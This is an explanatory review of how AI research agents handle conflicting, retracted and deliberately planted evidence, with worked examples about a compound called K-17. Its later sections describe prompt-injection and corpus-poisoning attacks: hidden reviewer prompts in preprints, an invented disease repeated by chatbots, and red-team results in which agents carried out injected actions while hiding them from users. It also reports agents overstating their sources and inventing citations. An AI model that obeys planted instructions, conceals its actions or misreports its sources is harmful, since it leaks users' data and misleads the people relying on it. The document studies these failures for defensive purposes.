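| Another species | 5 µM, for the mouse enzyme | The methods section |
| Distracting passage | An IC50 for K-71 against the same enzyme | The compound's name |
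| Disagreement | 8.0 µM in Paper A, 21 µM in Paper C | The pH in each paper |

Close reading can reveal that a passage is about the wrong species, the wrong compound or a different pH. A search engine won't reliably catch these mismatches, because the passages are still on the right topic. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine results from many studies, makes the same point about reviews, where a study can be on topic but have the wrong population, design or outcome. Retractions and corrections are harder to spot, because the notice often appears elsewhere and the agent has to look it up.

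### Follow the page or trust memory?

Retrieved evidence can disagree with a model's parametric knowledge, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict. A model that always follows the retrieved text will repeat its errors, but one that relies on its parametric knowledge will reject new findings, which are the main reason to search. Early studies, such as one by Longpre and colleagues in 2021 and *ClashEval* in 2024, found that models handled these conflicts unreliably and that false passages could override correct parametric knowledge.

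Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured both sides of the dilemma with 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. These are the average scores of six open models, all fairly small (4 to 14 billion parameters):

| Pages in the context | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| The correct page | 91.6% |
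| The incorrect page | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

The correct page added nine points and the incorrect one cost forty. If a share f of retrieved pages is incorrect, retrieving one page helps on average only when:

91.6 · (1 − f) + 42.5 · f > 82.4, or f < 0.19

So retrieval would make these models worse if more than about one in five retrieved pages were wrong. The threshold should be much higher for an obscure compound like K-17, because the model's memory of it is unreliable.

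Models tend to follow evidence even when it is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reported the results as if the treatment were real, though they could have answered "uncertain". Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, they gave that answer less than 13 percentage points more often than they did for the original trials. When the treatment was a SIM card, one model reasoned that it might be some kind of flat, absorbable material.

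It was reasonable for the models to accept the made-up words, since the name of a new drug looks just like a made-up word. But it is worrying that they treated poisons much the same way.

Newer models aren't obviously safer. In *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026), a persuasive sales pitch misled each of seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, in at least 87% of 31 cases. The task was judging sales leads, so the rate may not carry over to science.

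Zhang and Li found almost the opposite with gene data, where recent Claude and GPT models often kept a familiar answer that the data contradicted. Those agents had to work out the conclusion from the data themselves, whereas a misleading document states it in prose. That may be why models resist contradictory data but accept misleading documents, though the models and tasks also differed.

### One false paper in a long search

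A single false document can mislead a research agent even when it reads many other sources. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to two open agent frameworks, each running three different models. For each task, they generated documents supporting the same false conclusion and added them to the search results. Without these documents, the agents never adopted the false conclusion. With one, they adopted it in 54.7% of reports, and adding up to four more made little difference. Gemini Deep Research adopted it in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

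In the open frameworks, the false conclusion succeeded more often when presented as a research paper (61.0%) than as a social media post (37.5%). Its position in the search results made little difference (66.2% near the top, 64.5% near the bottom), so moving a doubtful paper down the list is not enough. The agent needs to exclude the paper or see a warning about it.

Timing had the largest effect. Agents adopted the conclusion 40.5% of the time when they received the documents before starting their research, compared with 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. Agents that received the documents early probably had a chance to find better evidence in later searches.

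When building their test, Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. The three models used in the agents were among those five, so they could identify the false documents when asked, but they often didn't do so during a long task. Some of the false conclusions concerned methods or events that don't exist, so an ordinary search might have returned nothing to contradict them.

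Verification helped, but only partly. In one framework, the adoption rate was 60% to 76% with no defence, 37% to 57% with an instruction to verify important claims, 20% to 58% when a second agent checked the finished report, and 15% to 62% with both. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

### Do research assistants use retracted papers?

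A model's memory is a poor guide to whether a paper has been retracted. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of the papers sampled, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. Without web access, the models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. In a test on 34,070 other articles, the models made only 28 false claims of retraction.

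These models also can't determine whether a paper has been retracted by reading it. When Thelwall prompted them to judge whether ordinary published articles had clear errors in their methods, the output was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles that received a verdict, depending on the model and journal. Warnings this frequent don't help identify retracted papers, so the retraction status has to come from an outside record.

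Tools that search the literature should be better at flagging retracted papers, but many were not in 2025. MIT Technology Review tested four of these tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an excerpt on beSpacific. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in a repeat test that August it cited only five of the 21.

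In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, starting with an overview of the topic and ending with why the journal had retracted the article. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't answer all five correctly for any article. Depending on the tool, topic overviews included between 13% and 53% of the articles without warning that they had been retracted.

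These results are over a year old, and tools can improve quickly, as Consensus did. The results also vary with the test. Tay found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that Ai2 ScholarQA and one mode of Elicit flagged a well-known retracted paper, while SciSpace, Undermind and others summarised it without a warning.

Checking whether a paper has been retracted is easy when a database lists the retraction. Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* documentation describes a retraction check that runs when the software fetches a paper's details. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that OpenAlex, a free index of research, flagged 392. The papers had all been retracted at least two years earlier, so OpenAlex might miss more recent retractions.

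The check can miss other problems. A PDF that the chemist downloaded before the retraction may carry no notice, and the software may fail to match it to a record. Journals can also take years to retract a paper, and many false findings are never retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for the theory, but an agent that retrieved only the earlier papers would see consistently positive results.

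### Five reviews and one withdrawn trial

A status check also does not flag sound-looking papers that rely on a retracted one. Suppose K-17 has become a drug candidate, and the agent finds five review articles that rely on a retracted paper and report that the drug prevents relapses. It also finds Trial 2, a newer study in which the drug showed no benefit. None of these six papers has been retracted, and a count favours the drug five to one.

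But all five reviews cite the same study, Trial 1, which its journal has since withdrawn. The agent never retrieved Trial 1, so it never checked it.

The size of the mistake can be worked out with Bayes' rule:

final odds = starting odds × one likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence

Suppose the agent initially gives the drug a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. A positive result like Trial 1's is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A negative result like Trial 2's is three times as likely if the drug doesn't work, so its likelihood ratio is 1/3.

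| How the agent treats the evidence | Odds | Chance that K-17 works |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent positive results and Trial 2 | 1/4 × 3⁵ × 1/3 = 20.25 | 95% |
| One positive result, cited five times, and Trial 2 | 1/4 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Trial 2 only, because Trial 1 was withdrawn | 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.083 | 8% |

Most of the error comes from counting one group of patients five times. That would be a mistake even if Trial 1 were sound.

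To correct it, the agent has to open each review, find the claim and follow its reference to the paper that reports the original data. It records an identifier for that data, such as the trial's registration number, and merges any reviews that share the same identifier. Then it looks up the trial's status. If a review combined Trial 1 with other trials, the agent also has to recalculate the combined result without Trial 1.

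The last row assumes that Trial 1's data are worthless, which isn't true of every retraction. Of the retraction notices Gracia analysed, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, but 11% cited plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication, which may leave the data intact. The agent should therefore read the notice before discarding the result.

Real papers rely on retracted work in this way. Gracia found that 53% of the sampled retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations that Gracia's AI reader could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Those 24 are examples, not a representative sample, because many publishers' sites blocked the check.

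### When the sources disagree

Two sound papers can also disagree, and an agent's answer can then depend on which it reads first. When Han and colleagues swapped the correct and incorrect pages, between 11% and 25% of answers changed, depending on the model. The reading order usually reflects only the search engine's ranking, so rerunning a close question with the papers in reverse order is an easy way to check whether the order affected the answer.

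Longer reports tend to hide disagreement. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing, meaning that a report's conclusion is stronger or broader than its sources justify. In one example, a report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a machine learning problem when the evidence showed only that it helps.

Their method collects evidence for and against each conclusion from the report's own sources, and a model then rates the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. The team considers conclusions rated 3 or higher materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, these made up 23% to 32% of conclusions for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because a person who scored some of the same conclusions agreed with only 62%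 of the ratings of 3 or higher.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure disagreement more simply. For each claim, a model labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant, and the score is:

contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

This is useful for finding claims that need a closer look, but it counts all documents equally. In the K-17 example it would give 1/6, which suggests that the evidence is mostly favourable, even though the only valid trial found no benefit. Checking every claim against every source also takes a lot of computation. A report with 40 claims and 30 sources needs 1,200 checks.

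### What the remedies cost

Dates and status labels are the simplest remedy. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as chance. When each passage had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. The labels nearly revealed the answer, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools, but the result makes sense because the models otherwise couldn't tell which version was newer.

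Each label requires a database lookup and a few tokens. The bigger risk is that a model will rely too much on dates. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models follow recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Such a model would favor a 2026 review that repeats the old 8.0 µM value over a 2025 correction. The label should therefore give the dates of the original measurement, any correction, and the paper that cites them.

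Ranking studies by quality takes more judgement. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) prompts a model not to go by the number of papers, since one strong study can outweigh several weak ones. Models may be fairly good at judging quality. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), they rated the reliability of cancer papers much as experts did, but largely missed the contradictions that a human reader had found inside those papers.

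A simpler filter is to accept only peer-reviewed sources. Jaradeh and Auer's *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI* recommends this as a first step before widening the search. This filter excludes recent preprints, which may contain the newest results, and lets through retracted journal articles. Zhu and colleagues' results show that a false claim is more persuasive when it looks like a paper, which is also a reason to judge a study by its design and sample size.

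Averaging conflicting values can produce a number that is wrong under both sets of conditions. The mean of 8.0 and 21 µM is 14.5 µM, so the chemist would weigh out 29.9 mg, but the correct amount is 16.5 mg at Paper A's pH and 43.3 mg at Paper C's. An agent should give both values with their conditions, although this takes longer to read, or ask which pH the chemist is using. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a scientific agent that keeps each finding's context and any unresolved conflict in its answer.

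Prompts asking for balance barely changed the scores in Liu and colleagues' tests. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the model the full text of its sources and told it to match each conclusion to the evidence. This cut the share of materially smoothed conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. However, the reports were 30% to 40% longer, and the model had to read every source in full, when it had previously opened few of the pages it cited.

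An agent can also abstain when the evidence conflicts. Han and colleagues trained a detector to predict which confident answers were wrong, and using it to decide when to abstain made the remaining answers considerably more accurate. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages in the context, and a real agent doesn't know which arrangement it has. When the context held only the incorrect page, a detector trained on other arrangements did slightly worse than guessing.

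Preferring primary data prevents the five-reviews mistake, but it gives up the work that expert reviewers have already done. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on questions from Cochrane reviews, which are widely respected summaries of medical evidence. They blocked access to the reviews, so the systems had to draw their own conclusions from other sources. The best system scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of its facts. Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score by 0.02 to 0.17.

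For most questions, it therefore makes sense to start with a good review and trace only the claims the answer depends on. In the five-reviews example, tracing takes at least seven more steps: opening the five reviews, finding Trial 1 and looking up its status. Some of those papers will be behind paywalls, and the agent should then say it could not confirm whether the reviews are independent.

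## What happens when someone plants text for an agent to retrieve?

Anyone who can post a preprint, edit a web page or add a record to a public database may be able to put text in a scientific agent's context. Most wrong papers are honest mistakes, but someone with a reason to mislead can write one deliberately. They can also write instructions for the agent to follow.

Such instructions can work because a model receives everything in its context as one sequence of tokens. The scaffold can label a retrieved page as a tool output, and developers train models to respect the label, but the model still has to infer which sentences are commands. Database software can avoid this problem by taking the command and the data separately, so a compound named "delete all records" does no harm. According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current models can't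 reliably separate commands from data, and that developers may never fully solve the problem inside the model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

### False claims and hidden instructions

A planted false claim works through the agent's normal behaviour. The agent finds the claim, treats it as evidence and cites it. Indirect prompt injection is text in a retrieved document or tool output that the model treats as an instruction. They put different parts of the chemist's work at risk:

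| What could change | Planted false claim | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | The agent reports an IC50 of 0.08 µM, with a citation | The agent leaves Paper C out of its answer |
| A tool call | The agent calculates 0.165 mg instead of 16.5 mg | The agent orders a chemical that nobody requested |
| Unpublished data | No direct effect | The agent sends the chemist's results to a stranger |

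Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same planted text can affect every agent that reads it.

Corpus poisoning means planting malicious text in a collection before an agent searches it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the text can persist across queries and sessions. One document could therefore affect everyone who asks about K-17 until somebody removes it.

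### Early attacks on retrieval

*RevPRAG* (2024) traces this research to 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described planting a little text on a website for a RAG system to retrieve. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) then set out two conditions for success. The search has to return the planted text, and the text has to change the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes | retrieved)

An attack works only if the planted passage is retrieved and then changes the agent's answer. If the passage is retrieved 90% of the time but changes the answer in only 2% of those cases, the attack succeeds 1.8% of the time. *PoisonedRAG* found that some earlier attacks failed because their passages were retrieved but rarely changed the answer, while others could change the answer but were rarely retrieved. The models in those tests, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are obsolete, but both conditions apply to any agent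 that searches.

In newer work, Zhu and colleagues added their false documents directly to the search results, so their success rates measure only the second factor. An attacker would still have to get a document into the results.

### An invented disease

Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg made up an eye condition, bixonimania, to see whether chatbots would repeat it. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints contained many clues that the condition was invented, including an acknowledgement of a professor at Starfleet Academy and a lead author whose name, according to Smithsonian Magazine, translates as "lying loser".

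The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among the chatbots that presented the disease as real. The Slop, a news site, adds that Perplexity put the disease's prevalence at one in 90,000 and that the false answers began within weeks. If that timing is right, web search probably supplied at least some of the text, since developers rarely train and release a new model so quickly. None of these accounts reports how often users received the false information.

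Osmanovic Thunström had expected preprints, "academia's sort of tabloids", to carry less weight. But Zhu and colleagues found that a scientific format may make false text more persuasive. Made-up terms can also mislead a chatbot without any search. According to Lenz, a fact-checking site, Mount Sinai reported in August 2025 that chatbots often confidently explained a fabricated medical term in a patient's case.

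*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that the invented disease also reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, where three researchers in India cited the preprints as real. *Cureus* retracted their paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. Until then, an agent that accepted only peer-reviewed sources could still have found bixonimania in one.

### Hidden instructions to reviewers

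According to Smithsonian Magazine, Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 arXiv preprints contained instructions to give a favourable review, hidden in white or tiny text and aimed at any language model a peer reviewer might be using. The researchers came from 14 universities in eight countries, according to Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, counted 18 manuscripts and sorted the instructions into four types, from simple demands for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Lin treats the practice as research misconduct.

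*Nature* noted at the time that nobody knew how often AI reviewers followed hidden instructions. The organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later hid their own instructions in submitted papers to catch reviewers using AI. A model that followed them would put telltale phrases in its review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes the method as effective, though some scientists objected that it erodes trust. Some models evidently act on hidden text, but a model that includes a harmless phrase might still refuse to inflate a score.

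A literature agent could receive the same text when it summarises one of these papers, since a PDF parser usually extracts characters whatever their colour or size. Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page would expose the difference, but it would require extra processing for every paper.

### Tests on agents with tools

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final reply. In one, the attack had to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then give the user a normal-looking summary.

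About 3% of 272,000 attack attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That claim seems too strong, because attacks that were visible in the agent's reply usually didn't count as successes, and a skilled attacker would probably succeed more often than the average participant.

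*INFUSE* (2026) reports a higher average, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a simpler check. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often carrying out the injected instruction as if it were a necessary step. So the chemist could receive the correct 16.5 mg from an agent that had also leaked data.

### Resistance rates in 2026

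Newer models resist known attacks much better. Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, turned the competition's attacks into a benchmark. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on a single attempt 0.1% of the time and at least once in 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

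Even a low rate matters if many agents read the same page. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of obeying a planted instruction, the chance that at least one obeyed would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic also warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded against three Claude models, without and then with extra safeguards:

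| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26 → 2.05 | 2.68 → 0.39 | 0.30 → 0.09 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 → 12.80 | 90.93 → 18.21 | 19.47 → 15.76 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 2.25 → 1.46 |
| Using a browser | 2.64 → 0 | 2.09 → 0 | 0.28 → 0 |

The browser test used a fixed set of attacks, while the other three used Shade.

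The results for Opus 5 vary most. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on it in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. The stronger coding attacker then succeeded in 91% of its attempts against the same model without the extra safeguards. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. With safeguards on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1.

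All of Fable 5.1's failures against the stronger attacker came from requests that a safety classifier had redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This matters for scientists because Anthropic also redirects some biology requests, to Opus 5, so the model that reads a planted page may not be the one the laboratory chose.

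The safest kinds of work are also hard to identify. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding but 78.6% on a computer screen after 200 attempts. The tasks, the form of the input and the available actions all differed between the two tests, though WorkOS concludes that only the actions did. Against Fable 5.1, Shade's attacks were instead far more successful in coding than on a screen.

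OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol's robustness is 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. Indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, therefore succeeded much more often (2.87% against 0.01%). These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the attacks differ. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests, so it trained its own automated attacker.

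These figures cover only injected instructions in general office, coding and web tasks, so they do not measure how often a model would accept a planted IC50 value.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is an allow-list, which restricts the agent to trusted sites or journals and would keep out most anonymous web pages. But most scientists would put arXiv on the list, and arXiv hosted the manuscripts with hidden instructions. Vetting each document is safer, but it takes work, and the person doing it may miss a careful forgery. Provenance records help afterwards because people can use them to identify which answers used a bad document.

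Developers can also train models to ignore commands in untrusted text, but more training examples don't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and notes that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to the defences they faced got past several that had reported a 0% attack success rate.

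Anthropic adds two checks outside the main model. Probes inspect tool outputs for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. If an attack had a 13% chance of passing the probes and an independent 10% chance of passing the classifier, it would pass both 1.3% of the time. An attacker who designs text to beat both could succeed more often. In the browser test, the checks together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, but the attacks had been written against an older model and did not adapt to the checks.

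Neither check is likely to stop a false IC50. The sentence contains no instruction, and the tool call that follows is an ordinary multiplication.

Because some attacks will get through, a scaffold should also limit what they can do. According to the security company Penligent, this is the central principle of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance. For K-17, one model could read web pages without access to unpublished data or any tool that sends messages. It would return only a number, a unit, a species, a pH and a source, and ordinary code would reject anything else. A second model, which never sees the pages, would do the calculation. An injected instruction could still make the first model return a false number, but it could not reach the chemist's data. The drawback is that the second model can't use anything on the page that doesn't fit the five fields, such as a warning that K-17 breaks down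 in light.

Human approval makes sense before an agent spends money, sends data or starts an instrument. The request should show the exact action and its inputs, because the agent's summary may leave out the harmful part. Asking the chemist to read the whole tool log is unrealistic. Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. People may also start approving requests without checking them if they receive too many.

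### An open or a closed collection?

A closed collection, like the LIGO assistant's, is harder to poison because an outsider first has to get a document into it. But it will lack many relevant papers, especially new ones.

Suppose an agent with a closed collection answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. With an open collection it answers 80, but gets one of them wrong because of planted text. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, the agent scores 60 with the closed collection and 79 − c with the open one. The open collection is better if c is less than 19.

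For reading and answering questions, the open literature is usually the better choice if the risk of injected instructions is ignored. But a single successful injection could make a chemist's agent disclose a year of unpublished results, whatever the chemist had asked. An agent with access to private data or instruments should therefore use a vetted collection. A separate agent without that access can search the open literature for anything missing from the collection.

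## Does a citation show that a claim is supported?

Most readers never see an agent's tool log. They see a sentence with a citation after it, which should let them check the claim without repeating the agent's search. Whether it does depends on three tests, each of which takes more work than the one before:

1. The cited item exists. Ordinary code can check this by looking up the identifier.
2. Its content supports the claim. A person or a model has to read it.
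3. The answer came from it. Someone has to change the evidence and run the agent again.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. The first document states this, and the second only mentions Berlin. Both citations pass the first test, but the second citation fails the second test. If the model generated the answer from its training and then searched for a matching document, the first citation fails the third test.

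The third test is easy to get wrong. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan copied words from a model's answer into a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. Without the copied words, the model cited that passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had picked passages it was already citing. With the copied words, it cited the passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of its new answers, so that high rate is not evidence that the copied words attract citations.

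For the chemist, the second test usually matters most. If Paper A reports 8.0 µM, the citation is useful even if the number came from the model's training data.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise the second test over a whole answer:

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims that need support

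Suppose the agent gives the chemist this four-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| K-17 inhibits the human enzyme with an IC50 of 8.0 µM at pH 7.4. | Paper A, a review | Both support it |
| At another pH, the IC50 is 21 µM. | Paper C, Paper B | Paper C supports it, but Paper B is about solubility |
| K-17 dissolves in the buffer at 80 µM and is stable for a week. | Paper B | Paper B supports only the part about dissolving |
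| The chemist should weigh out 16.5 mg. | None | None |

Three of the five citations support their whole sentence, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. If partial support counts, precision rises to 80% and recall to 75%. Readers can learn little from a published figure without knowing whether it counts partial support.

An agent can improve either measure while making the other worse. If it deleted every citation except the one to Paper A, precision would be 100% and recall would be 25%. If it attached every paper to every sentence, recall might rise, but precision would fall.

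### OpenBioRQ

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, applied the first two tests to agents working on 12,553 unanswered biomedical questions from papers, trial registries, and the research priorities published by health bodies. Because these questions have no answer key, there is no expected source that a model could reproduce without checking that it supports the answer.

Jeong first had to show that the questions were open. A model given only the source's description of each question never labelled one as answered. With access to later papers and trial results, it changed its label for 56.5% of a sample of 200 questions. A further check of the 657 hardest questions found none that had been resolved, though it could have missed an answer in a guideline or a review.

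The agents had up to ten rounds with ten tools, which search PubMed, trial registries, and databases of drugs, genes and proteins. For grading, a strong model wrote five to eight criteria for each question, and Jeong froze this checklist before any judge used it. Each criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3 and gets a verdict v of 1, 0.5 or 0:

score = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A score of at least 0.5 counts as solving the question. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. Its criteria have a total weight of 18: 5 for mentioning two relevant facts, 6 for acknowledging two gaps in the evidence, 2 for citing real preclinical studies, and 5 for avoiding two kinds of false claim.

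Freezing the checklists raised the rank correlation between AI judges from 0.35 to 0.82. But an answer could still pass without citing anything, because acknowledging the gaps and avoiding the false claims would be enough to score 11/18, or 0.61. The solve rate is therefore weak evidence about citations, which Jeong audited separately.

### Real papers, wrong claims

The citation audit covered 4,863 citations produced by three open-weight models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4). About 35 of them (0.7%) did not resolve to a real record. Jeong's first attempt overcounted these more than tenfold because it treated temporary rate-limit errors as missing papers.

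The second test gave a much worse result. GLM-5.1 judged each cited record by its title and abstract and found that 15.9% did not support the claim at all. Claude Opus 4.7, a judge from a different model family, found 10.6%.

In one case, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PubMed identifier. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial in its text, but the identifier belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

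| Model | Citations judged | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong paper, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| All | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

If 35 of the 4,863 citations did not resolve, about 4,828 did, but the percentages use smaller totals, 4,649 for the 15.9% and 4,745 for the 10.6%. The paper doesn't clearly account for the missing citations. They can't change the result much, since 15.9% of 4,649 is about 739 citations, or 15.3% of 4,828. The mix of models matters more, because DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations and a plain average of the three models' rates would be 30%.

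The "wrong paper" category is also narrow, because it excludes citations that partly support their claims. GLM-5.1 rated 37.4% of the citations as supporting their claims and 46.7% as partly supporting them. Precision is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. The ratings didn't use the body of the papers, so some of the partly supported claims may be fully supported there. However, a check of 149 full texts gave almost the same wrong-paper rate (16.1%).

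No medical expert has checked these verdicts. A non-expert author labelled 50 citations, chosen to include many that the judges had flagged or disagreed on. The author marked six as wrong, while GLM-5.1 marked 18 and Opus marked 11. Both judges had flagged five of those six, which supports their verdicts in the clear cases. For the other citations they flagged, either the judges were too strict or the non-expert accepted papers that were only on the right topic. The models in the audit were also weaker than the frontier agents that Jeong tested on the questions themselves, so the rates may not apply to those agents.

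### Agents that stop using their tools

OpenBioRQ also recorded how often agents answered without calling any tool. On a broad set of 1,969 questions, this happened 20% to 31% of the time, depending on the model. On a harder set drawn from research-priority documents, the rate rose to 65% for GLM-5.1 and 62% for DeepSeek-V4, but was 22% for Qwen3.6. In these cases, the agents either declined to answer or relied on memory.

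Abandoning tools may be less irrational than it looks, since GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% of the 657 hardest questions with tools and 30.8% without them. It abandoned tools most often in medical AI and least often in oncology. Jeong suggests this may reflect how much the biomedical databases return on each subject.

GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the questions with tools and 60.8% of the same questions without them, a gap of about 39 questions that is probably not due to chance. This doesn't quite fit Jeong's conclusion that tools gave no measurable advantage. Citations also earn only a small share of the marks on the checklists, so a test like this would understate how much retrieval helps.

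When an agent abandons its tools, anything it then cites has to come from memory. GLM-5.1 invented the most identifiers of the three models (about 15% of its citations), mostly for clinical trials, and it had produced them "based on training knowledge".

### Inventing references from memory

Models that cite from memory invent references far more often. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 13 models made up between 14% and 95% of their citations. Across the models, the rate was 28% for publications dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025, which would make sense if the models had little or no training text about recent papers. GPT-4o without retrieval also invented most of its references in OpenScholar's tests.

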